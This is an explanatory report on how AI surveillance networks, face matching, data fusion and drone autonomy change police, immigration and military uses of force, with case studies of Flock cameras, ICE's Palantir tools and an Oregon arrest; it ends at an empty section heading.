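# Surveillance, Robots and Concentrated Computing Power in AI-Run Enforcement and Warfare

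## The steps and the people behind a use of force

AI-run enforcement and warfare is the use of artificial intelligence to do work that police officers, immigration agents, intelligence analysts and soldiers do when a state uses force. Sensor networks take over much of the watching, and military robots, so far mostly drones, take over some of the fighting. The networks consist of cameras, plate readers, phones, drones, radars and satellites that feed a common system. Both the networks and the robots depend on compute, the processing power that governments and companies use to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

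All of this can reduce the number of people a state needs for a given amount of force, but the reduction varies by step. Almost any use of force by a state has five steps: someone detects a person or object, identifies it, decides what to do, acts, and checks the result. Together, these steps make up the chain of force.

Surveillance covers detecting and identifying. An analyst who puts names to the faces in a street recording has done surveillance even if nothing follows. Enforcement begins when an official uses that information to make people inside the state's territory comply with its rules, by a fine, an arrest, a deportation or violence. Warfare goes through the same steps against an armed enemy, but under a different legal test. Police need grounds to think that a particular person broke a law, whereas in war a place in the enemy's chain of command is usually enough to make someone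 a lawful target. Human Rights Watch (2003) accepted on that ground that the United States could lawfully target Iraqi leaders who held military command during the 2003 invasion, but criticised how it carried out the attacks.

### An arrest

Police have always relied on unpaid members of the public to detect crime. If someone breaks into a house in an American city, the police will probably hear of it from the owner or a neighbour, if they hear of it at all. *The Justice System*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' guide to how American criminal cases proceed, notes that much crime never comes to police attention. The police learn of the rest from victims and other citizens, informants, investigators, and officers who come across a crime.

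Sometimes the police catch a suspect on the spot. Otherwise a detective has to work out who committed the crime from witnesses, fingerprints or footage, and often the crime goes unsolved. If the detective identifies a suspect, an officer has to decide whether to act and how. If there is time, the police can ask a court for an arrest warrant. An *Anonymous Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026) to Congress quotes the standard description of a warrant as a court's command to arrest a particular person for a stated crime and bring that person before a judge. Officers then physically take hold of the suspect.

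Other people review the arrest afterwards. A prosecutor decides whether to file charges, and if none are filed, the police must release the suspect. A judge must see anyone who is charged "without unnecessary delay" and decide whether there is probable cause to hold them. In serious cases a grand jury may also look at the evidence. So a burglary arrest involves a witness, a detective, the arresting officers, a prosecutor and a judge before any trial, and several of them can end the case on their own.

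Immigration arrests involve fewer people from outside the executive branch. The *Anonymous Whistleblower Disclosure* describes Form I-205, the "warrant of removal", which an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official drafts and signs based on a final deportation order, typically from an immigration judge. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so the whole decision can stay inside the executive branch. Because no neutral magistrate signs the form, agents had used it only for arrests in public places. The disclosure objects to a May 2025 ICE memorandum on using it to enter homes.

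The number of agents has not fallen along with the number of signatures. In January 2026 there were about 3,000 federal agents in Minneapolis, roughly five times the size of the city's police department, according to a reporter whom WBUR (2026) interviewed. *Trump's deportation push is rewiring U.S. policing, ACLU report says* (Axios, 2026) cites the American Civil Liberties Union's figure of more than 25,000 federal officers from outside ICE whom the government diverted to immigration work during 2025, including an estimated 9,161 FBI personnel. That total covers anyone diverted at some point in the year, so fewer will have served at any one time. Even so, the "act" step and the work around it still involve many people.

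### An air strike

At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, American forces received a report that Saddam Hussein was in a particular Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. These times come from *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), an essay by a serving Air Force officer on the kill chain, the military's term for the procedure behind such strikes.

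The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides that procedure into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These fit the five-step chain fairly well. "Find" means detecting the target, "fix" means identifying it and determining its position, "track" means continuing to follow it, and "target" is the deciding step. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) records that the service issued a revised edition of the publication that year.

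Sensor crews and intelligence analysts do the finding and fixing. The JSTARS, an American radar aircraft, carried about 18 people to pick out what mattered on the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The All-in-One Kill Chain*. In Baghdad the lead apparently came from an intercepted satellite phone.

The decision then falls to staff in an air operations centre. They check the proposed target against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which military lawyers help to draft. They estimate the harm to bystanders, choose an aircraft and a weapon, and seek approval to engage from the air commander, a subordinate with delegated authority or, for some sensitive targets, someone higher up. The Air Force warns that this decision can be the longest step. For strikes planned in advance, detailed work generally starts 72 hours ahead, and a headquarters usually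 has five daily strike orders in progress at once, from one in early planning to one being assessed. For an unplanned strike, staff must make the same checks in minutes, with less time to consider details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack.

The bomber's crew acted, dropping four 2,000-pound guided bombs. Air Force doctrine requires the weapon's operator to receive and understand the order. An officer explains in the U.S. Air Force's *Cleared hot* that drone crews fire under the same rules of engagement as other bomber crews.

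Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* defines battle damage assessment, the check on a strike's results, as mainly an intelligence job. The day after the Baghdad strike, an American general told reporters that it was too early to assess the result (Garamone, 2003, *Coalition Targets Senior Iraqi Leaders; Basra Liberated*). Human Rights Watch (2003) later reported that the bombs had killed 18 civilians and destroyed three homes, and that residents saw no evidence that Saddam Hussein had been there.

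Identification was the weakest step, because the phones that Iraqi leaders favoured could be located only to within a hundred-metre radius, which in a city covers many houses. Human Rights Watch found that none of fifty acknowledged attempts to kill leaders from the air had succeeded. Yet judged by speed, the April 7 strike went very well, and Benitez recalls that within days people were saying it deserved medals. A faster process with the same hundred-metre error would have hit the same houses sooner. The people who assess a strike can only count what it destroyed, and cannot reverse a mistake the way a judge can by freeing someone the police wrongly arrested.

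### What the software does

Computer vision software labels what is in an image, for example by identifying a shape as a truck or matching a face to a passport photo. It is used in the detecting and identifying steps. Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, began in 2017 as a computer vision tool for analysts. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes how these analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment.

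Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, work on text. They can summarize reports, find matching details in separate files, or let an officer question a database in ordinary English. They are used mostly between the identifying and deciding steps, where they affect what the decision-maker reads. They can also produce fluent but false statements that a busy reader may not catch.

Autonomous navigation software steers a vehicle without a pilot. It combines data from cameras, motion sensors and maps to work out where the vehicle is and how to reach a given point, if necessary without satellite positioning. It serves the acting step and, on its own, plays no part in choosing whom or what the machine attacks. Press coverage often uses "autonomous" both for drones that fly themselves to a point on the map and for drones that choose their own targets, although these are very different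 capabilities.

### Remote control, autonomy and the loop

A remote-controlled machine is operated by a person elsewhere over a radio or satellite link, while an autonomous machine carries out the task using its own sensors and software. Most military drones have been remote-controlled, and taking the pilot out of the cockpit reduced the number of people needed by less than the word "unmanned" suggests.

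The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists more than 200 people for one 24-hour patrol, including 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators, 30 people in video crews, 12 in signals intelligence, 77 in maintenance and 39 in leadership. The pilots and sensor operators make up about an eighth of the total. Other counts differ, probably because they include different jobs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for a patrol by Predator or Reaper drones and about 260 for the larger Global Hawk, including some 160 imagery analysts. The U.S. Air Force once ran 60 Predator and Reaper patrols a day, drawing on more than 30 career fields. All these figures date from when the Predator still flew, and they are a baseline rather than a description of current staffing.

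Small drones need far smaller teams. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Russian and Ukrainian forces typically use three to six people to hit a target with one small drone. The team includes a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who makes the decision.

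The degree of control a person keeps over the machine is usually described in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve the target. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with no further human action. A system of this last kind can be simple. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, gave Schogol, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, the example of an AI-enabled sensor that detects movement and a weapon that then fires automatically.

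International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. US policy defines them by the operator's role more than by the weapon's sophistication (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still count as autonomous. The Pentagon has not promised to keep a human in the loop either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted shortly before the 2023 update that the phrase appeared nowhere in the Pentagon's policy.

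A weapon's place on this scale can also depend on its settings. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons are capable of full autonomy, and the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because policy requires it. The military could take the human out of the loop for those weapons by issuing an order, without any new engineering.

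### Where the computing happens

Engineers train an AI model by running a very large number of examples through it, such as labelled photographs, while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the right answers. Training the largest models takes many thousands of chips and weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model on new data, such as a video frame, a number plate or a question. A single inference takes little computing power, but surveillance needs a great many. Ten thousand cameras, each sending five frames a second for analysis, require 50,000 inferences a second, day and night.

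Those inferences can run in a data centre, a building full of networked chips that receives the cameras' pictures. A data centre can run large models and hold records from many sources, but a device that has lost its connection cannot use it. The alternative is edge computing, in which a smaller model runs on a chip inside the camera, drone or vehicle. This gives faster answers and keeps working when the connection fails, but power and memory are tightly limited, and the device can consult only the records it carries.

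In war, enemies attack the link between a drone and its operator, which CSIS calls the tether. Most of today's drones drift off course or fall when their radio is jammed, and this is the military case for onboard autonomy. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything on its own, from planning the route to choosing how to strike. It considers Russia's V2U drone the closest. Later in the same paper, CSIS writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that judgement unless "fully autonomous" has a looser meaning there. Edge computing is also different from autonomy. A roadside camera that reads number plates on its own chip does edge computing, but it has no power to act on anyone.

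### What "AI-run" can mean

"AI-run" can describe software that only sorts evidence and leaves people to read it and draw the conclusions. Decision-support systems do more, ranking suspects or recommending targets while a person formally decides. A more autonomous system does nearly everything itself but waits for a person's approval. Benitez sketches a missile that leaves the aircraft before anyone has fixed the target, finds it on the way, sends back the evidence and waits for approval. He adds that if approval came before launch, the missile could complete the chain with no further input. The most autonomous machines act without anyone's approval of the particular target.

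Most systems in use today lie between the two ends. Software does much of the detecting and identifying, a person approves the action, and officers, pilots or remote-controlled machines carry it out. The label "autonomous weapon" is harder to apply when separate software directs the weapons. CSIS argues that a program that assigns targets to hundreds of drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator, even if each drone is simple. On that view, inspecting a drone would not show who or what made the decision.

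The burglary arrest and the Baghdad strike both needed people at every step, and some of those people could have said no. According to an old argument, rulers are restrained partly by their need for many people's help, which any of those people may refuse. Which steps still need people, how many do they need, and does it matter if the number falls?

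## Sensor networks and the cost of watching everyone

Detecting and identifying people requires both collecting data, through cameras, banks or phone companies, and examining it. Collecting data became cheap decades ago, but examining it stayed expensive because it took up people's working hours, so nobody looked at most of the footage and files.

Bank reports show how large the gap became. When a customer's transactions look like money laundering or fraud, American banks must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN receives about 4 million a year. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, host Patrick McKenzie estimates that nobody reads 99.99% of them, though no audit supports that figure. Officials can also search the database,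 and ICE agents do so about a million times a year. But a search mostly finds people officials already have in mind, while reading every report could reveal people nobody suspected.

If each report takes ten minutes to read, reading a year's 4 million reports would occupy about 330 full-time staff. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text or an image. If each report were 2,000 tokens, a model priced at 10 cents per million tokens could read them all for $800. Someone would still have to investigate the reports it flagged, which takes far longer than reading them. McKenzie says that around 1980, when the system was new, the federal government could handle only about 100 complex prosecutions a year.

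Intelligence agencies had the same shortage. Garrison Lovely, McKenzie's guest, recalls retired officials admitting that they could not review even 1% of what they collected. Analysts relied on keyword searches and transcribed many calls by hand. When information about people exists but is too much trouble to find, they have a protection that American lawyers call "practical obscurity", which shrinks whenever reading takes less labor.

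### From a sighting to a record

Raw video is hard to search, so a vision model saves a short description of each frame, such as "man, red jacket, backpack", with the time and the camera's location. Many systems also save a list of numbers that represents each frame's content, so that a typed query can retrieve matching frames. Lovely compares this to having a police officer on every corner writing everything down in a notebook, which most people would consider a police state.

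A plate reader photographs each passing vehicle and turns the plate into text. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) describes how cameras from Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, also log the make, model, colour and other identifying details, so officers can search for a car when no witness caught the number. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, police had little to go on except a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Providence had more than 70 Flock cameras, with 30 days of stored records. A search gave police the full plate and showed that the car had passed the cameras 14 times since the start of the month. They learned that the car was a rental and traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire in less than a week.

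Phones produce location records without any camera. Many apps pass on the phone's coordinates and the time, along with an advertising identifier, which is a code that different apps can share. Data brokers buy and resell these records. The records may not include a name, but the place where a phone is kept most nights is probably its owner's home.

Government agencies are among the brokers' customers. They often buy records in bulk, and most of the people in those records are not suspected of anything. An agency can buy data that it might need a warrant to demand, which Lovely calls the "data broker loophole". Phone companies sell access too. *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), from the surveillance news digest Crow's Nest, reports that an internal document shows ICE has paid AT&T millions of dollars for phone records. Buying saves agencies labour as well as paperwork, because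 the seller has already collected and sorted the data.

A police drone records its own position, height and camera angle along with its video. Software can use these to work out where each person or car was, and the footage can go into the same database as the fixed cameras' records. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* describes how Flock has added drones, video cameras and gunshot detectors to its plate readers and connected them all.

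Data fusion joins all these records. Some share an identifier. A plate leads to a registered owner, and the owner to an address and a driving-licence photo. Time and place can link records that have no shared identifier. Suppose a city has a million phones, and one in a thousand is nearby whenever a certain car passes a plate reader. The first sighting leaves about 1,000 candidates. If people moved independently, only about one phone besides the driver's would also be near the second sighting by chance, and a third sighting would almost certainly leave only the driver's phone. Real commuters share roads and hours, so it would take more sightings, but a network that logs a car 14 times in two weeks has more than enough.

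Fusion also spreads mistakes. If someone lends their car to a friend, the license plate identifies the wrong person, and so does every record the software links to it.

### The price of watching every camera

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated what it would cost to have AI look through every surveillance camera in the United States. The estimate assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens a frame, and an openly available model at 10 cents per million tokens. A year contains about 3.15 million ten-second intervals, so the sum is:

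100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $31.5 billion a year

That is about $315 per camera. Paying people to watch the feeds would cost far more. If one guard could follow ten screens, round-the-clock cover would take about 42 million guards working 40-hour weeks, equal to roughly a quarter of all employed Americans. Dwarkesh argues that this lack of manpower has kept mass surveillance impractical, and that AI removes it.

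The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't account for access to the cameras. Shops, offices and homeowners own a large share of them, and many record to on-site devices that no police system can reach. Flock told Axios that it has over 120,000 cameras, about 0.1% of 100 million (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). Owners can join such a network voluntarily, and homeowners' associations were Flock's earliest customers, but owners can also leave. Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, dropped its link to Flock after a public backlash. To get all 100 million feeds, a government would need a great many owners to cooperate, or a law that compelled them to.

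The estimate looks much more realistic for cameras already on a network. Processing footage from Flock's 120,000 cameras would cost about $38 million a year on the same assumptions. That is less than a tenth of the company's annual recurring revenue, which Gioino puts at more than $500 million.

Bandwidth need not be a major obstacle. A camera that sends one 100-kilobyte picture every ten seconds averages 10 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary home connection can carry. Continuous video would need far more. Edge computing, which processes images in the camera itself, would cut the traffic to a line of text per frame, but every camera would need a better, more expensive chip.

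At one frame every ten seconds, the system would miss most passing cars, because a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 130 metres between frames. A pedestrian covers about 14 metres. This rate is enough to detect a crowd or a parked van, but it would miss most punches and thefts. At five frames a second, the bill rises fiftyfold, to about $1.6 trillion. A cheap motion filter could reduce the cost by discarding the many frames in which nothing has changed, and a small specialised program can read number plates for much less than a general-purpose model. The estimate covers only the model's input, so generating a description of every frame would cost extra.

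Dwarkesh then assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, which would reduce the cost to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. The essay doesn't derive this rate, and past price falls don't guarantee later ones. But the conclusion would hold at a slower rate: if the cost fell threefold each year, it would be about $370 million by 2030. Cameras, connections, storage and technicians will not get cheaper nearly that fast, and they would soon make up most of the expense.

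$30 billion is a fair price for a coarse look at images, most of which the government cannot get. Access has replaced cost as the barrier to watching, and it depends on contracts, laws and the owners' consent.

### How face matching works

Face matching software can identify a person, which a description such as "man, red jacket" cannot do. The software finds the face in a picture, and a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The software then compares two templates and reports a match if their similarity score is above a threshold set by the system's owner. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

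Unlocking a phone takes one comparison. Finding a stranger takes a comparison with every face on a list, and each comparison is another chance of error. Patrick Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the formula. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability FMR, and the list holds N people, the probability that a search produces at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when that product is small

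Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. Each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering a false alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alerts. A list ten times longer would produce ten times as many, unless the casino raised the match threshold. Some newer algorithms, however, keep the false-alert rate roughly constant as the list grows.

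Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises results up to March 2026. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million, the best algorithm failed to match two police mugshots of the same person about one time in 500. When the best mugshot algorithm searched a gallery of visa photos for people photographed at a kiosk, it missed about one in 30. The technology is still improving. The supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its error rate on NIST's visa and border test had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it did not publish the rate.

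Street cameras give worse pictures than kiosks. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of angle, lighting, sharpness and resolution within which face recognition software works reliably. The envelope has widened a lot. In Grother's 2026 demonstration, algorithms picked the right man out of 12 million people from a photograph in full profile. Outside the envelope, the software can fail to find anyone, and very small or blurred faces can also raise the rate of false matches. A face 32 pixels wide has so little detail that it can resemble many people.

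Error rates also differ between groups. Among the ten best algorithms in NIST's tests, false matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The size of the gap is disputed. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and cameras and labelling errors also vary by country. The chief scientist of one leading supplier told the Federation that the difference in practice is a factor of about 1.5.

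Detectives often use the software another way, submitting a picture of an unknown suspect and asking for the closest faces in a database, perhaps the top eight, however low the scores. If the suspect is not in the database, all eight are wrong. A reviewer then has to choose among faces the software picked for their resemblance to the suspect, and Grother notes that most people are bad at comparing strangers' faces. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches.

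### False alerts in a crowd

Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist. Its usefulness depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose a million people pass, five of whom are wanted, and the system recognises 90% of wanted people and gives a false alert for 1 in 100,000 of the others. It would produce about 10 false alerts and 4.5 true ones, so roughly two in three alerts would be wrong, even though the system is right about almost everyone. With 50 wanted people in a crowd of the same size, it would produce 45 true alerts and still about 10 false ones.

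Two British police forces have had similar false-alert rates with live facial recognition, around 1 in 300,000 faces, but very different results. The Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. London's cameras led to 1,010 arrests in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, or more than 80 arrests for every false alert. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The most likely reason for the difference is that more people on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist walked past its cameras.

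These are the police's own figures, and they leave out wanted people who walked past unrecognised, whose number is unknown. The totals also count faces rather than separate people, so a daily commuter may appear in them many times.

The false alerts may not fall evenly either. Eight of the ten in the force's annual report for the year to September 2025 involved black people, the BBC reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said, correctly, that the sample was very small, and called the imbalance statistically insignificant. But even if half of the people scanned had been black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 18. The software may make more errors on black faces, or black people may be heavily represented on the watchlist, which would give them more chances of a false match.

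Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts in a large network. Flock's license plate readers record 20 billion scans a month. A face-matching network that made as many scans, with London's false-alert rate, would produce about 67,000 false alerts a month, and someone would have to check each one.

### The networks in 2026

The United States has the most detailed public figures, at least for plate readers. Flock operates in more than 6,000 communities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although other counts range from 5,000 to 12,000, probably because some include private customers. Its 20 billion monthly scans average about 70 per registered vehicle in the country. Flock normally deletes records after 30 days, and in August 2026 it began recommending seven. But contracts can differ, and Gioino reports that one with the Los Angeles police lets the company keep data for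 five years.

Flock's network has met resistance. Between August 2021 and May 2026, 82 Flock contracts ended early or lapsed, 39 of them in the last five months, though the company says it is still gaining customers much faster than it loses them. Part of the opposition comes from officers using the system for private purposes. A Florida officer allegedly ran more than 700 searches for his estranged wife's car in under two years. Following her in person would have taken most of his time, but searching the network required only a login. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents of misuse or error, including wrongful stops.

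China's networks are larger, but outsiders know less about them. The government has installed police cameras in cities under a programme called Skynet, and in the 2010s it extended coverage to villages under another, Sharp Eyes. In an early Sharp Eyes pilot in Shandong province, residents could watch local cameras on their televisions and alert the police, so unpaid people did monitoring that software could not yet do. In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit forecast that China would have more than half a billion cameras by 2021, including private ones. Estimates since then vary so widely that any total for 2026 is a guess. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has used face recognition widely to watch Uyghurs.

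Britain has published more results from live facial recognition than any other country. Most deployments have used vans, but between October 2025 and March 2026 the Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Smaller forces have also used the technology, with mixed results. Norwich police scanned over 7,000 passers-by in November 2026 without a match, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026). Software scans the faces in these operations, but officers still have to be on the street to stop people. The Croydon trial led to about 170 arrests, one every 35 minutes by the police's count, which implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months.

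### Do the networks reduce crime?

The networks help solve some crimes. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* reports that in 2025, police in the North Carolina city cleared 134 cases with Flock's help, 92 of them by arrest, and recovered 87 stolen vehicles. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports the company's much larger claim that its scans help officers investigate a million crimes a year, which would still mean about 240,000 scans for each crime. Helping to investigate a crime can mean anything from finding the culprit to running one search that led nowhere, and neither figure shows how many of the cases police would have solved anyway.

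Evidence that the cameras prevent crime is weaker. The Metropolitan Police said that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% during the trial compared with the same months a year earlier, and that offences it categorises as violence against women and girls fell by 21%, as the IET reported in *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*. That comparison cannot separate the cameras' effect from the effects of other changes during the year. The police also chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and crime in places chosen at a high point tends to fall somewhat even without intervention. A better test would randomly assign cameras to some of a group of similar town centres and compare crime in those with and without them.

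## How police and immigration agencies turn data into action

Before a plate reading or face match affects anyone, an official has to find it, connect it to an offence and act on it. Automated enforcement means giving some of that work to software or a machine. It has four degrees, which agencies often combine.

| Degree | What people no longer do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable record | Gather files from separate offices | Decide whom to look up, and everything after that |
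| Ranked list of people | Choose whom to look for | Check the lead, find the person, make the arrest |
| Automatic penalty | Decide each case | Hear appeals and deal with those who refuse to comply |
| Machine sent to the scene | Travel there and take the first look | Steer or supervise the machine, and usually make the arrest |

The speed camera ticket is the most familiar automatic penalty. New York City's cameras photograph cars going more than 10 miles an hour over the limit near a school, and the city fines the registered owner $50. A technician checks the photographs, but no officer considers whether the driver deserved a ticket.

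### From case files to a map of targets

Lawsuits and leaked documents have revealed a lot about ICE's tools. The agency keeps its searchable records in a case management system from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. According to the Quaker campaign group AFSC (2026), the system combines a person's immigration and employment history, biometrics, location data, financial activity and license plate with information such as family relationships from data brokers.

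In April 2025, ICE ordered an extension called ImmigrationOS. ICE's contract notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), lists three functions: selecting people to arrest according to ICE's priorities, tracking in near real time who has left the country on their own, and managing each case from identification to removal. That September, ICE awarded Palantir another $29.9 million, and the award notice described ImmigrationOS as "currently being deployed" (reproduced in HigherGov's *Investigative Case Management (ICM) Immigration OS Continued Support*, 2025). Kimery's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026) reports that a year later ICE was still linking its separate databases and had 12 AI applications in use.

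Some of ICE's AI does clerical work. In its published inventory of AI uses, ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes a language model that summarises tips from the public before an analyst reads them (*AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*).

Another Palantir tool, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), comes closer to a ranked list. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the first report on it, describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their address. The score rates how likely the person is to live there, not how dangerous they are. The user guide covers finding people, building a list, getting a supervisor's approval and sending officers to make arrests, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir's surveillance tech allegedly fuels indiscriminate and violent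 ICE operations*.

DHS describes ELITE much more modestly. In its inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS says that commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and that officers review the results before acting. On that basis, DHS decided that ELITE was not "high impact", a label that would have brought stricter risk checks. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that the label applies when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

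Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, contrast that account with sworn testimony that officers use ELITE to choose whole areas to visit. The accounts could both be accurate if the language model only extracts addresses and the app around it maps and scores them. But agents act on the map, so a rating based on the language model alone leaves out the part that matters most to the people on the map. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues also found no public information on how accurate the tool is or how ICE trains agents to use it.

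ELITE's addresses come from many sources, including the Department of Health and Human Services. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, August 2026) reported that ICE also wanted to feed a commercial data broker's records into a Palantir system.

Removing data has proved harder than adding it. In January 2026 officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for low-income people, gave ICE records on millions of people, including legal residents, which a court order did not allow. ICE passed the data to Palantir. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports that Medicaid officials then sent ICE the same file again by mistake. ICE staff deleted it, but a wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. Palantir said it had purged its data. An ICE official conceded that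 the agency could not be sure it had found every version.

### An arrest in Oregon

On October 30, 2025, ICE agents in Woodburn, Oregon, arrested a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. Because of her lawsuit, agents had to explain under oath how they used these tools. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the testimony and Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's findings, which cover every step from the map to the arrest.

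One officer described ELITE as "kind of like Google Maps", except that it marks people with an "immigration nexus". That could mean any past contact with immigration authorities, including by people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens. The team acted on intelligence from ICE's Portland office and went to an apartment complex that one member called "target rich" because several cars there had owners with an immigration or criminal history.

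The agents read out license plates at random, and a colleague checked them against a database. When a man got into a white van, the check showed that its registered owner was on a target list. The agents followed the van without confirming who was driving.

During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer was not sure whether the match was her. A search with a second picture returned someone else. The agents arrested her anyway, and ICE moved her to a detention centre in Washington state the same day. It released her within days, after her lawyers went to court.

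One agent testified that ELITE can show 100% confidence in an address and still be wrong, and added, "You still do your checks" (The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy*). Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Under a target like that, an officer who rejects a doubtful lead has to find another one, which makes the human check weaker than it looks in the inventory.

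In February 2026 Kasubhai barred ICE from making civil immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the agent first determines that the particular person is likely to escape before one can be obtained. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that ICE must also report such arrests every thirty days, and that the government appealed in April. The injunction restores an individual decision before the arrest but does not stop ICE from using either app to find people.

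### Identifying people on the street

An officer using the Mobile Fortify app photographs someone's face with a phone, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which compares it with stored images. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips, and the system searches a fingerprint database. The app then shows possible matches with names and other details. It draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and a collection that large contains many lookalikes.

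ICE does not let people decline a scan by its facial recognition app. It keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that match nobody. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* takes these details from a DHS privacy document. It also cites WIRED's finding that ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026. That is nearly 400 scans a day since the app launched.

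DHS classifies Mobile Fortify as high impact. Officers had been using the app since May 2025, but its entry in DHS's 2025 inventory, *Mobile Fortify*, lists the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and appeal process as "in progress". A coalition letter from the privacy group EPIC (2025) quotes an earlier DHS policy under which a face match could not be the "sole basis" for enforcement. Illinois has sued over the app, arguing that it amounts to a national biometric register of people under no suspicion (Biometric Update, *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*).

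Local police have begun to do some of the scanning. In November 2025 CBP released a similar app for officers who do immigration work under agreements with ICE. After a scan, the app tells the officer to contact ICE or to let the person go. Officers no longer have to judge someone's immigration status, but because most local police know little about the subject, they would also struggle to notice a mistake.

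In June 2026, a DHS document revealed a second app for local officers, the ICE Task Force Module. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that more than a thousand agencies could eventually get it. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* reports that officers can use it on people they stop in their own communities. ICE would gain the help of thousands of local officers without hiring anyone.

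### More leads, more agents

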